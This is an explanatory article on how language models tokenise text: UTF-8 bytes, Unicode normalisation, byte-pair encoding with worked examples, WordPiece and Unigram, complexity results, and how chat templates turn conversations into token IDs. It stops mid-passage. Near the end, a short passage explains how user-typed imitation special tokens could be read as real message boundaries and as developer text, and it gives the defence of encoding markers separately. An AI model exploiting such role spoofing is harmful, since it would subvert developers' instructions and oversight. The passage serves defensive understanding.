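# Tokenisation in language models: how text becomes vectors, and what a fixed vocabulary limits

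## Text, bytes and the units a language model reads

Tokenisation turns text into the units a language model works with. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, all of which appear on a fixed list called the vocabulary. It then replaces each token with an integer, the token ID. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character, a single byte or a control marker. The fourteen existing tokenisers compared in *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) have vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

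A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token in the text so far. For every token in the vocabulary, it estimates the probability that the token comes next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training means running the model over a lot of existing text and adjusting the parameters, a little at a time, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model looks up one learned vector, called an embedding, for each token ID and works with vectors from then on, so no step handles letters directly.

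### How computers store text

Text is already a sequence of numbers before a tokeniser processes it. The Unicode Standard assigns each character an integer called a code point. According to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of that standard, 1,114,112 code points are available, and they are usually written as "U+" followed by a hexadecimal number. The small Latin "a" is U+0061, or 97 in decimal.

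A code point is an abstract number, and storing it requires a rule for turning it into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The rule that matters most for language models is UTF-8. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) assigns one byte to code points up to U+007F, two to those up to U+07FF, three to those up to U+FFFF, and four to the rest.

| Character | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8 (hexadecimal) | Number of bytes |
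|---|---|---|---|
| a | U+0061 | 61 | 1 |
| é | U+00E9 | C3 A9 | 2 |
| 日 (Chinese, "sun" or "day") | U+65E5 | E6 97 A5 | 3 |
| 😀 | U+1F600 | F0 9F 98 80 | 4 |

In UTF-8, "é" takes two bytes. Its code point, 233, is 11101001 in binary, which needs eight bits, and a one-byte code has only seven free. A two-byte code has the pattern 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, with eleven free bits. Filling these from the right and padding with zeros on the left gives 11000011 10101001, or C3 A9 in hexadecimal. The opening bits of the first byte give the character's length in bytes, and every later byte starts with 10, so a program can find character boundaries from any point in the stream.

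Two details of UTF-8 matter for language models. First, byte length depends on the script, not on how much a text conveys. UTF-8 keeps the one-byte codes for the 128 characters of ASCII, an older American standard, so unaccented English takes one byte per letter. Yergeau's example of the Korean word for the Korean language takes nine bytes for three characters. Most everyday Chinese characters take three bytes each, but rarer ones, such as U+233B4, "stump of tree", take four. Second, not every sequence of bytes is text. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, and a byte from the middle of a character means nothing by itself, so a program that writes one byte at a time can produce something that is not text.

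### One word, two encodings

Unicode allows more than one way to write some characters. Yergeau gives "é" as the example: it is either the single code point U+00E9 or a plain "e" followed by U+0301, an accent that attaches to the letter before it. So there are two ways to store "café":

- with the single "é", four code points and five bytes: 63 61 66 C3 A9
- with "e" and a combining accent, five code points and six bytes: 63 61 66 65 CC 81

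The two should look identical on screen. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) classes such pairs as canonically equivalent and defines standard forms that convert every string to one or the other. The composed form, NFC, uses the single "é", and the decomposed form, NFD, uses the letter and the accent. The Consortium's FAQ page, *Normalization*, advises that programs should always treat equivalent strings as equal.

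A tokeniser receives only the stored sequence, though. Unless it normalises the text first, the two versions of "café" are different strings and will usually produce different token IDs. Altıntaş and colleagues note that existing tokenisers treat normalisation differently. The Unicode Consortium says that much of the text on the internet is already in the composed form, so training text presumably contains far more of the five-byte "café" than the six-byte one. But the file manager on Apple's computers still decomposes file names, so a user who copies one into a prompt may include the separate accent.

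Normalising text to NFC is fairly harmless, but the stronger forms can erase differences that carry meaning. They also merge characters that are used in similar ways, turning "i⁹" into "i9" and the single character "¼" into "1/4", so the Unicode Consortium warns against applying them blindly to arbitrary text. Even these forms leave some look-alikes distinct. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" remain different characters because Unicode encodes the letters of different scripts separately.

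### Words, characters and pieces of words

Given text in this form, a designer has to decide how large the model's units should be. Whole words are the obvious choice, and most language-processing systems used them for a long time. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021) traces that history. The first difficulty is defining a word. Splitting at spaces works passably for English, but "don't" could be one unit, two ("do" and "n't"), or three ("don", the apostrophe and "t") if punctuation marks are also split off. Spanish "dámelo" combines "give", "me" and "it" in one written word, and Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words.

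The more serious problem is words that appear rarely or never in the training text. Sorensen and Choi report in their lecture slides, *Tokenization*, that Webster's third edition has about 470,000 words and that Merriam-Webster added 690 more in September 2023, including "rizz" and "goated". A dictionary also leaves out most surnames, product codes, web addresses and misspellings. Making the list longer has limited benefit because word frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank. The thousandth most common word appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one, and words far down the list appear too rarely for a model to learn much about them. A word list also treats "run", "ran" and "runs" as unrelated entries, so the model can't use their similar spelling to apply what it learns about one to the others.

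Developers replaced words missing from the vocabulary with a single marker for "unknown". University of Washington lecture slides give the example of a sentence about being a fan of the Milky Way, in which the marker replaces "Milky". Mielke and colleagues raise three objections to this method. The marker is unusable in text generated for readers. It also removes the words, often names, that identify what a passage is about. And in languages that build many forms from each stem, rare words make up too much of the text to discard.

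Researchers tried for some years to fix the word-based design. One approach computed a word's input vector from its letters, which gave rare words a better representation. But the models that used it to generate text still chose the next word from a fixed list, so they could not write any word outside it.

At the other extreme, the units could be characters or bytes. The 256 byte values can represent any stored text, so no word is ever unknown, but the sequences are much longer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of the same design on the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, each for about 100 billion tokens. Those tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with a tokeniser that treats every byte as a token, and about 471 gigabytes with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma-2 model. A model reading bytes would therefore need a sequence about 4.7 times as long for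 the same text, and would train on about a fifth as much text for the same number of tokens.

Computation grows at least as fast as the length of the sequence. Attention, in which a standard model relates each position to the others, grows quadratically, so a sequence 4.7 times as long needs about 22 times as much attention computation. Most of the remaining computation grows in proportion to length. Total computation therefore increases by a factor between 4.7 and 22, depending on how long the text is. The University of Washington slides describe run time as quadratic in sequence length, which is strictly true only of attention.

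Reading characters also has a drawback that is harder to measure. The model must learn for itself that d, o and g in that order have something to do with dogs. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) argues that using bytes does not do away with tokeniser design, because the work of finding structure in the text moves into the model, which needs the capacity to do it. Some models read bytes directly, and newer designs group the bytes to recover some of the lost speed.

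The compromise was to use pieces of words. A frequent word gets its own token, and the tokeniser builds a rare one from shorter pieces, down to single characters or bytes if necessary. Most current systems choose the pieces by frequency, commonly with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent adjacent pair of tokens. Sequences stay short because most running text consists of common words. Alqahtani and colleagues cite work by Schmidt and others suggesting that over 90% of common words are single tokens, which may be one reason comparisons between tokenisers often show only small differences.

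How a tokeniser splits text affects what a model has to learn. Altıntaş and colleagues use "dogs" as their example. If the tokeniser splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but it has to combine that with an "s" that marks the plural. If "dogs" is a single token, the model doesn't have to combine anything, but it has to learn from the contexts of "dogs" that the word is related to "dog". Which of these happens depends on how often strings occur in the text used to build the vocabulary, regardless of grammar. A vocabulary built from web pages full of the typo "teh" may well include "teh" as a single token, while a regular but uncommon plural is split into several.

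### The vocabulary comes first

Developers normally create a model's vocabulary by running a separate program over a body of text, and they fix it before the model's training begins. Training then adjusts the embeddings together with the model's other parameters. Both the vocabulary and the embeddings are usually frozen when training ends, so using the model does not change them. Further training may change the embeddings, but the vocabulary stays the same unless developers deliberately extend it.

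A model's vectors are learned during training, but its vocabulary is fixed beforehand. The clearest evidence is how often developers take a vocabulary from somewhere else. Altıntaş and colleagues report that Meta's OPT models use the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-2 unchanged, and that the Pythia models use one made for GPT-NeoX-20B. In their own experiment, they took fourteen existing tokenisers, none of them built for the model in question, and trained a new model with each. All fourteen models performed reasonably on standard tests.

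One reason to keep tokenisation separate from learning the vectors is that training adjusts numbers by small amounts, which works for a vector but not for the choice of whether "dogs" is one token or two. Some researchers have proposed learning the cuts and the vectors together anyway, so that the cuts adapt to what helps the model. Alqahtani and colleagues are sympathetic to this aim and criticise current practice for treating tokenisation as "a static, detached process", but they see problems of stability and efficiency in joint training. If the cuts keep changing, the model is learning vectors for pieces that may disappear.

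Because the vocabulary is usually built before the model is trained, the text used for each can differ. A string can be frequent enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to get an entry, but hardly appear in the text used to train the model.

### Three meanings of "represent"

A claim that a model cannot represent a piece of text may be about the tokeniser, the embeddings or the output, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others.

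A tokeniser with a fixed vocabulary may be unable to encode some strings. For example, the tokeniser of T5, a Google model from 2020, cannot encode curly braces, which according to Altıntaş and colleagues makes T5 models a poor fit for many programming languages. Byte fallback solves this problem by including all 256 byte values in the vocabulary, so that every string can be encoded, though the encoding may be long.

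A weaker claim is that the string has no well-trained vector of its own. If a tokeniser splits "dogs", the word has no vector of its own, but the model can still handle it by combining the pieces. Even a string that is a single token may lack a well-trained vector, because training barely changes a token's random starting values if the token almost never occurs in the training data.

The remaining possibility is a limit on predictions. A model scores every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, by comparing each with a single vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The model may therefore be unable to produce some probability distributions over the vocabulary, whatever values that vector takes. This could be true even if every string has an encoding and every token has a well-trained embedding.

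Any tokeniser with byte fallback can encode the rare Chinese character for a tree stump, U+233B4, as the bytes F0 A3 8E B4. But the character is unlikely to have its own token, so the model has to treat it as a run of bytes that also occur in many other characters. To write it, the model must give enough probability to the right byte four times in a row.

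## How the vocabulary is learned from a body of text

Byte-pair encoding, the most common way of building a vocabulary, takes a body of text and a target number of entries. The program that runs it works as follows:

1. Split the text into chunks, roughly one per word, and count how often each distinct chunk occurs.
2. Spell out every chunk in single characters or bytes, which become the first entries in the vocabulary.
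3. Count each pair of adjacent tokens within the chunks.
4. Join the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs. Add that token to the vocabulary and save the join as a merge rule.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the vocabulary reaches its target size.

This procedure always produces the same vocabulary from the same text, target size and tie-breaking rule. Developers call it "training" a tokeniser, although it has no adjustable parameters.

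### Four merges by hand

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) includes a toy corpus in its code: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. These words use ten different letters, so the vocabulary starts with ten entries, and spelling out the corpus takes 79 tokens.

The letters "e" and "s" are adjacent in "newest" and "widest", so the pair's count is 6 + 3 = 9. No pair has a higher count, so "es" becomes the eleventh entry. The program then recounts, with "newest" now stored as n-e-w-es-t.

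| Merge | New token | Count of the pair | Tokens left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| e + s | es | 9 | 70 |
| es + t | est | 9 | 61 |
| l + o | lo | 7 | 54 |
| lo + w | low | 7 | 47 |

After four merges, "low" is a single token, "lower" is low-e-r, "newest" is n-e-w-est and "widest" is w-i-d-est. Another eight merges would make every word in the corpus a single token.

Two of these choices were ties. At the start, "st" occurs nine times, as often as "es", and "ow" is as frequent as "lo". Here, ties are settled by merging the pair counted first, as in the code by Sennrich and colleagues when it runs on current versions of Python. "es" comes before "st" in "newest", so it is merged first. If "st" had been merged instead, the next merge would still have produced "est", but the vocabulary would contain "st" instead of "es".

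Once "est" exists, "es" never appears on its own in this corpus, though it stays in the vocabulary. Sennrich and colleagues give the real example of "safeguar", which in their training text was always part of "safeguard". Such leftovers are one source of under-trained tokens, which rarely appear in the model's own training data.

Their version of BPE also adds a marker to the end of each word, which distinguishes "est" at the end of a word from "est" in the middle. With the marker, the third merge would join "est" to the marker, a pair that occurs nine times, and "lo" would be formed in a later merge.

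### From file compression to GPT-2

Philip Gage published byte-pair encoding in 1994 as a way to make files smaller. His method replaces the most frequent pair of bytes with a byte value that does not appear in the file, and records the replacement in a table. In "aaabdaaabac" the most frequent pair is "aa", and replacing it with Z gives "ZabdZabac". Replacing "ab" with Y then gives "ZYdZYac", and replacing "ZY" with X gives "XdXac". Undoing the replacements in reverse order restores the file.

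Sennrich and colleagues used the same merging to build a vocabulary rather than to compress data. They learned the merges once, from the training text of a translation system, and applied them to later text. Each merge added a vocabulary entry instead of using up a spare byte value, so they could choose any number of merges.

The researchers wanted to improve the translation of rare words. Translation models of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and relied on a dictionary for the rest. Of 100 rare words the researchers examined in their German data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A model that can translate the parts of a compound may be able to translate the whole, and it can often copy a name piece by piece.

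The gains in translation were modest. On BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations, eight English-to-German models combined scored 24.7 with BPE and 24.2 with the dictionary method. A cruder scheme, which kept 50,000 whole words and cut all others into pairs of letters, scored 25.3. BPE was generally better than the dictionary on rare words, but slightly worse on words that never occurred in the training text. BPE's advantage was that it could spell practically any word with a fixed and fairly small vocabulary, whereas the letter-pair scheme could not produce some words in the test set.

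A vocabulary that starts from characters cannot encode a character missing from its training text. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) avoided this problem by running BPE on UTF-8 bytes, with all 256 byte values in the vocabulary before the first merge. Starting with every Unicode character would have achieved nearly the same thing, but would have required far more than 100,000 entries.

Byte-level merging ignores character boundaries, so it can produce tokens that are not valid text by themselves. For example, it may join the last byte of one Chinese character to the first byte of the next. Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026), in *Faster Superword Tokenization*, prevent this by separating the characters of Chinese, Japanese, Thai and several other scripts before merging starts.

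### What pre-tokenisation rules out

The splitting in step 1, called pre-tokenisation, restricts the vocabulary more than any later step. Merges happen only inside a chunk, so no token can extend across a boundary. Most tokenisers split the text with a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) that separates words, numbers, punctuation and runs of spaces. The space before a word usually belongs to that word's chunk. "New York" therefore becomes "New" and " York", and as Altıntaş and colleagues point out, it cannot be a single token however often it occurs.

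The patterns differ between tokenisers. GPT-2's pattern splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the pattern for BLOOM, an open multilingual model, leaves it whole, so it can become one token. Patterns also differ in how they group digits, which affects a model's arithmetic.

One argument for the restriction is linguistic, since without it BPE tends to produce tokens made of the end of one word and the beginning of the next. The practical argument is that training is faster. Because chunks don't interact, the program can store " the" once with a count of several million, and update that one record when a merge affects it. Schmidt and colleagues report that a standard BPE program takes 59 seconds on a gigabyte of text. BoundlessBPE, an earlier method of theirs that allows some merges across boundaries, took 4.7 days of processor time on the same amount of text because it kept whole documents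 in memory.

But the restriction also limits how much a larger vocabulary can shorten a text. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) found that BPE with 200,000 entries averaged 4.45 bytes per token on English data. Even if every word in their test text had its own entry, the average would be only 4.68, the mean length of a word with its space. Most later entries are therefore increasingly rare words that shorten the text very little. The limit does not apply to Chinese and Japanese, because text without spaces gives the pattern few places to cut. Some tokens in the vocabularies of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cover several Chinese words or even a sentence, and Liu and colleagues see no sign that this has hurt the models.

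### Letting tokens cross spaces

SuperBPE, which Liu and colleagues propose, runs ordinary BPE until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, called the transition point. It then stops splitting the text at spaces and continues merging, so common phrases such as "by the way" can become tokens. In their example, the 40-byte sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with BPE and 7 with SuperBPE.

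SuperBPE's two stages compress text better than allowing merges across spaces from the start, because BPE never undoes a merge and early merges across spaces interfere with better ones later. When the ban on these merges was lifted at 80,000 vocabulary entries and the final size was 200,000, SuperBPE averaged 6.63 bytes per token.

Liu and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters using the same amount of computation, changing only the tokeniser. The best SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% over 30 tests, against 39.8% for BPE, and needed 27% less computation to process a given text. The gain averaged 9.7 points on multiple-choice tests, but their published scores imply an average gain of only about 0.3 points on the other 18 tests. The evidence is therefore stronger for the saving in computation than for a general improvement in ability.

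Bits per byte, a common measure for comparing such models, would not settle the matter. It is a model's total prediction loss on a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, calculated it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. SuperBPE still scored 0.88 bits per byte better than BPE because it cuts the text into fewer tokens.

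Schmidt and colleagues have since eliminated most of the computing time needed to learn such tokens. Their program first runs ordinary BPE to the full vocabulary size. It then finds runs of neighbouring chunks that each contain a letter and are already single tokens, and counts identical runs together, much as BPE counts words. Finally, it goes through the ordinary merges again in order, comparing each one's count with that of the best available phrase. The more frequent of the two gets the next vocabulary entry, so nobody has to choose a transition point. The program produces the same result as the original BoundlessBPE, but processes a gigabyte in about ten minutes. Their variant of SuperBPE is equally fast but stricter than the original, since it allows only merges between whole chunks.

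### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece and Unigram, the main alternatives to BPE, score tokens by how well they predict the text. Both can be explained with a simple model of language in which each token has a fixed probability, whatever comes before it.

WordPiece also builds tokens by merging, but it picks the merge that most increases the likelihood of the training text, meaning the probability the simple model gives it. Suppose the text contains N tokens, with a occurring n_a times, b occurring n_b times and the pair ab occurring n_ab times. If the other probabilities stay fixed, merging the pair raises the log-likelihood by about

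$$n_{ab}\,\log\frac{N\,n_{ab}}{n_a\,n_b}$$

The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. Many tutorials give a simpler score, n_ab / (n_a × n_b), which leaves out how often the merge would be useful. On the toy corpus, where N is 79 at the start, the criteria select different first merges.

| Pair | Count (BPE) | Gain in log-likelihood | Simplified score |
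|---|---|---|---|
| es | 9 | 14 | 0.06 |
| st | 9 | 20 | 0.11 |
| lo | 7 | 17 | 0.14 |
| id | 3 | 10 | 0.33 |

BPE merges "es" first because of the rule for ties. The likelihood criterion selects "st", since "s" and "t" never occur apart in these words, while "e" often occurs without "s". The simplified score is highest for "id", which occurs only three times but whose letters occur nowhere else.

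Unigram, which Taku Kudo introduced in 2018, works in the opposite direction. It starts with far too many entries and removes those that contribute least. The probability of a particular split into tokens x₁ to x_m is the product of their probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}p(x_i)$$

A string usually has several possible splits, so its probability is the sum over all of them. The log-likelihood of the whole training text D is

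$$L=\sum_{s\in D}\log\sum_{x\in S(s)}P(x)$$

where S(s) is the set of ways to split string s into entries of the current vocabulary. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with all single characters and a large number of frequent substrings.
2. Estimate the token probabilities that make L as large as possible. The program does this by alternation: it calculates how often each token would be used, weighting every split by its probability, then resets each token's probability to its share of that use.
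3. For each entry, calculate how much L would fall without it.
4. Keep the entries whose removal would cost most, for example the top 80%, and discard the rest. Single characters always stay, so that every string made of them can still be split.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the vocabulary is down to its target size.

Suppose the tokens "low" and "w" each have probability 0.1, while "lo", "l" and "o" each have 0.05. The total probability of the word "low" is then 0.10525, the sum of 0.1 for the whole token, 0.005 for lo-w and 0.00025 for l-o-w. Removing "lo" lowers this total by about 5%, and removing "low" lowers it by about 95%. Unless "lo" is important for other words, Unigram discards it and keeps "low", whereas BPE keeps both. Unigram can also use its probabilities to sample different splits of the same word. Alqahtani and colleagues say that Unigram is often better aligned with linguistic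 structure, particularly in languages with many word forms, but requires more computation.

BPE has nevertheless become the standard, and Schmidt and colleagues say that virtually all current large language models use it. The GPT, Llama and Pythia tokenisers all use BPE. WordPiece is mainly associated with Google's BERT models. Google's T5 and the multilingual models XLM-RoBERTa and XGLM use Unigram. SentencePiece, often listed alongside these methods, is a Google software library that offers both BPE and Unigram.

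### The text behind the vocabulary

With all three methods, the vocabulary depends on the text the developer supplies, which is usually a sample of the training data. Liu and colleagues built their vocabularies from 10 gigabytes of text, less than 1% of what they later trained their models on. The typo "teh" can get its own token from such a sample, which is harmless, but competition for places in the vocabulary can have stranger results.

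Suppose the toy corpus also includes a forum page on which the username "xqj" appears eight times. The first two merges are still "es" and "est". But the pair "xq" now has a count of eight, more than the seven for "lo", so the third merge makes "xq" and the fourth makes "xqj". If the vocabulary has room for only four merges, it includes the username but not "low". BPE counts every occurrence, so eight on one page have the same effect as one on each of eight pages.

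If the developer then leaves that forum out of the model's own training text, "xqj" stays in the vocabulary but almost never appears in that text.

Training a tokeniser on more text does not always improve its compression. Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, trained tokenisers on amounts of text from about a thousand to 100 million characters. Training on more English did not reliably improve compression of Turkish, Chinese or program code. Even on new English text, BPE with 16,000 entries compressed slightly worse after training on 100 million characters than on 10 million, though with 64,000 entries it kept improving. The researchers think a small vocabulary suited to a large and varied collection is not necessarily the best one for a particular sample.

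### Why nobody computes the best vocabulary

BPE is a greedy method that makes the best merge available at each step and never undoes an earlier one. In the toy corpus, four merges leave 47 tokens. Adding the four whole words to the vocabulary instead would leave only 16, one for each word occurrence. BPE needs twelve merges to reach 16 tokens because it must build every long token from shorter ones, which take up vocabulary entries of their own.

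An efficient algorithm that always finds the vocabulary leaving the fewest tokens is very unlikely to exist. *Tokenisation is NP-Complete* (Whittington, Bachmann and Pimentel, 2024) proves that two versions of the problem are NP-complete. In one, the algorithm chooses the entries freely and each string is split into as few tokens as possible. In the other, it chooses an ordered list of merges, as in BPE. Checking whether a proposed solution reaches a given token count is easy, but a fast method of finding one in every case would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

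The proof for freely chosen entries rewrites a known hard problem as a tokenisation problem. The known problem is to set variables to true or false so that as many statements as possible hold, where each statement has the form "A or not B". The proof can be written with two characters for each variable, such as "A" for true and "a" for false, and a separator "#", so that "A or not B" becomes the string "#A#b#".

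Whittington and colleagues allow one new vocabulary entry per variable. They also add many copies of strings such as "#A#", "#a#" and "#A#a#", which force the best vocabulary to contain exactly one of "#A#" and "#a#" for each variable. Choosing the vocabulary therefore amounts to setting the variables. The string for a statement, such as "#A#b#", shrinks from five tokens to three if the vocabulary contains "#A#" or "#b#". Having both saves no more, because they overlap at the middle separator. Each statement's string thus saves two tokens exactly when the statement holds, so the length of the shortest encoding gives the largest number of statements that can hold together.

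This construction needs more distinct characters as the number of variables grows, while real tokenisers work with 256 byte values. *Tokenisation over Bounded Alphabets is Hard* (Kastreva, Whittington and colleagues, 2025) proves that both versions remain NP-complete even with an alphabet of two symbols. It also shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to come arbitrarily close to the best token count. For freely chosen entries, *How Hard Is Tokenisation?* (Ion, Mateiu and colleagues, 2026) rules out even a guarantee of staying within a factor of M^(1−ε) of the best count for a text of M characters, however small the positive number ε. Leaving the text as single characters already guarantees a factor of M, so the best possible guarantee is only slightly better.

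Much stronger guarantees are possible when success is measured by the number of tokens saved. Kastreva and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-character text that could be reduced to 100 tokens at best. A method that reduces it to 200 tokens produces twice the minimum but still saves 800 of the possible 900. By this measure, Ion and colleagues found an algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as desired for any fixed alphabet. They also cite a proof by Baliga and others that a greedy method called GreedTok always achieves at least 27.5% of the maximum savings. Kastreva and colleagues consider the token count the more natural measure, because the cost of running a model depends on it.

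These results concern the worst case, including datasets designed to be difficult, so they do not show that BPE does badly on ordinary text. A developer also may not want the smallest token count. The four whole words that would compress the toy corpus so well would split "lowest" into low-e-s-t, whereas the merges that BPE learned give low-est. In the SuperBPE experiments, the setting that produced the fewest tokens did not give the best test scores. A fast greedy method that works well in practice is therefore a reasonable choice, even though its output is not guaranteed to be optimal.

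### Learning the cuts with the model

Ideally, developers would choose the vocabulary that makes the finished model perform best, but finding it would mean training a model for every candidate. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (Dauncey and Wattenhofer, 2026) avoids this by having one model learn where to cut the text while learning to predict it.

The model reads and writes bytes, so it has no learned vocabulary. A few initial layers turn the bytes into vectors, and a small component calculates the probability of a cut at each position. The model then samples cuts from those probabilities. Only the vectors at the cuts go through the larger middle part of the model, which saves computation. The final layers then predict the next byte at every position in the text.

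A cut is either made or not, so training can't adjust it slightly. Dauncey and Wattenhofer therefore use a technique from reinforcement learning. The system tries cuts, and when good predictions follow one, training makes cuts in similar places more likely.

This signal is very noisy, since some passages are easy to predict wherever the cuts fall. The researchers therefore subtract the score that the initial layers achieve on their own, and give less weight to predictions further from the cut. They also have to train the model towards an average of one cut every five bytes. Otherwise it would cut after every byte, which gives the middle layers the most input but saves no computation.

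With 147 million parameters, the model learned to cut text mostly at spaces and line breaks, although nothing in its design refers to words. It reached 1.297 bits per byte on new text. An otherwise identical model that used a BPE tokeniser's boundaries reached 1.299, and evenly spaced cuts gave 1.376. The head start that Schaeffer and Koyejo found does not affect this comparison, because all these models predict bytes from the same small set. Two earlier methods of learning the cuts did no better than 1.372.

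The learned cuts thus matched those of BPE, within the margin of error. The experiment did not include an ordinary language model with a BPE vocabulary, so the result is not evidence that the model would match one. Dauncey and Wattenhofer consider their models too small to judge the effect on language ability, and note that comparable byte-reading designs have outperformed token-based ones only when trained with several hundred times as much computation as their own models.

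## How a prompt is turned into token IDs

A tokeniser encodes text by turning it into token IDs, and decodes IDs by turning them back into text. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, which documents a widely used open-source library, divides encoding into four stages:

1. Normalisation changes the characters themselves, for example by converting the text to a standard Unicode form or to lower case. Many tokenisers skip this stage.
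2. Pre-tokenisation splits the text into chunks, as it did when BPE learned the vocabulary.
3. The main algorithm, usually BPE, cuts each chunk into tokens and looks up their IDs.
4. Post-processing adds any special tokens the model expects, such as one that marks the start of a text.

Decoding replaces each ID with its characters or bytes and joins them, but it cannot undo normalisation. If a tokeniser converts "Paris" to "paris" before assigning IDs, those IDs decode to "paris". According to Hugging Face's *Components*, the library therefore records which part of the original text each token came from.

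To encode a prompt, the tokeniser splits each chunk into characters or bytes, then applies the saved merge rules in the order BPE learned them, using each one wherever it fits. It does not count pairs at this stage. The word "lowest" does not occur in the toy corpus, but the tokeniser can still encode it using the four merges learned from that corpus.

| Merge rule | "lowest" after applying the rule |
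|---|---|
| none yet | l-o-w-e-s-t |
| e + s | l-o-w-es-t |
| es + t | l-o-w-est |
| l + o | lo-w-est |
| lo + w | low-est |

Suppose the ten letters have the IDs 0 to 9 and the merged tokens follow in the order BPE created them: "es" is 10, "est" is 11, "lo" is 12 and "low" is 13. The tokeniser then encodes "lowest" as 13, 11.

The order of the merge rules affects how a word is split. If BPE had continued to twelve merges, the vocabulary would also contain "lowe", a step on the way to "lower". A tokeniser that always took the longest match from the left would then split "lowest" into lowe-s-t. BPE would still produce low-est, because earlier rules would have joined "e", "s" and "t" into "est" before it reached the rule for "lowe".

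### A real sentence

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's open-source tokeniser, encodes the sentence "tiktoken is great!" with the vocabulary of GPT-4o:

| Token | "t" | "ikt" | "oken" | " is" | " great" | "!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 83 | 8251 | 2488 | 382 | 2212 | 0 |

The IDs are only labels. The exclamation mark is 0 because this vocabulary begins with the visible ASCII characters in their standard order, and "t" is 83 because it comes 83 places later.

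A leading space can change a token's ID. In GPT-3's vocabulary, "2" is 17 but " 2" is 362, so the model receives the two 2s in "2 + 2 = 4" as unrelated numbers. The tokenisers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o separate a digit from the space before it. Both 2s are then 17, but the sum takes seven tokens instead of five because two of the spaces become separate tokens.

Capital letters also have their own IDs. "T" is 51 in the same ASCII order, and no merge rule that starts with "t" applies to it. If the vocabulary contains a capital "L", "Lowest" becomes L-o-w-est under the toy merges. The rules for "lo" and "low" don't apply, so the word takes four tokens instead of the two needed for "lowest".

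### Characters outside the vocabulary

The toy vocabulary does not contain a capital "L". Some tokenisers replace such a character with an "unknown" token, as word-based systems did with whole words. With the toy merges, "Lower", "Power" and "Tower" would all become unknown-o-w-e-r, and neither the model nor the decoder could distinguish them. T5 cannot represent curly braces for the same reason.

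Byte fallback avoids this loss by using the character's bytes instead. OpenAI's guide encodes the nine-character Japanese phrase for "happy birthday", お誕生日おめでとう. The GPT-3 tokeniser produces 14 tokens and splits five of the characters across two tokens each. The GPT-4o tokeniser produces eight tokens but still splits 誕 (bytes E8 AA 95), with the first two bytes in one token and the last in another.

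Neither of these tokens is a complete character by itself, so OpenAI warns that decoding tokens one at a time can lose information. A program that shows a model's output as it arrives has to wait for the rest of the character before displaying it.

### How a model receives a conversation

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, so the sequence has to show where each message begins and who wrote it. The software that runs the model does this with a chat template, which joins the messages into a single text with markers between them. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes the template for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in which each message begins with a special token, a role name and a line break, and ends with another special token and a line break. The usual roles are "system" (for the developer's instructions), "user" and "assistant".

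To get a reply, the software adds the opening of an assistant message and lets the model continue. The model has learned to produce an end marker when the reply is complete, and the software stops there. GLM-4.7, another open model, instead ends its replies with the marker that would open the next message.

The tokens added to format a conversation take up part of the input. By OpenAI's count, a conversation containing only the user message "tiktoken is great!" takes 13 tokens with GPT-4o: six for the text, one for the word "user", three for the message's format and three to start the reply. OpenAI calls these counts estimates because the format can change between models.

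Each special token has a reserved ID. Hugging Face's library never splits a special token into smaller ones, and by default it leaves them out when decoding, so users normally don't see them. Many templates write each special token as a string of ordinary characters, which the tokeniser later converts to the reserved ID.

A user can type the same characters, perhaps just to ask how chat templates work. If the software treats the combined text as one string, the tokeniser cannot distinguish the user's markers from the template's. Part of the user's message could then become a real boundary between messages, and the model would process the text after it as if someone else, possibly the developer, had written it.

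The remedy is to encode messages separately from the markers. The software turns off recognition of special tokens when it encodes typed text, so an imitation marker becomes a series of ordinary tokens. It inserts the reserved IDs for the real markers itself. The model receives different IDs for the real marker and the imitation, even if they look identical on screen.

### Many token sequences for one text

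Ordinary text also has more than one possible token sequence. The vocabulary that encodes "lowest" as low-est also contains "lo" and each individual letter, so the sequences lo-w-est and l-o-w-e-s-t decode to the same word, although the tokeniser never produces them.

The canonical tokenisation of a text is the one sequence that the tokeniser itself produces. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, use a simple test. Decode a sequence T and encode the result:

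$$\mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(T)) = T$$

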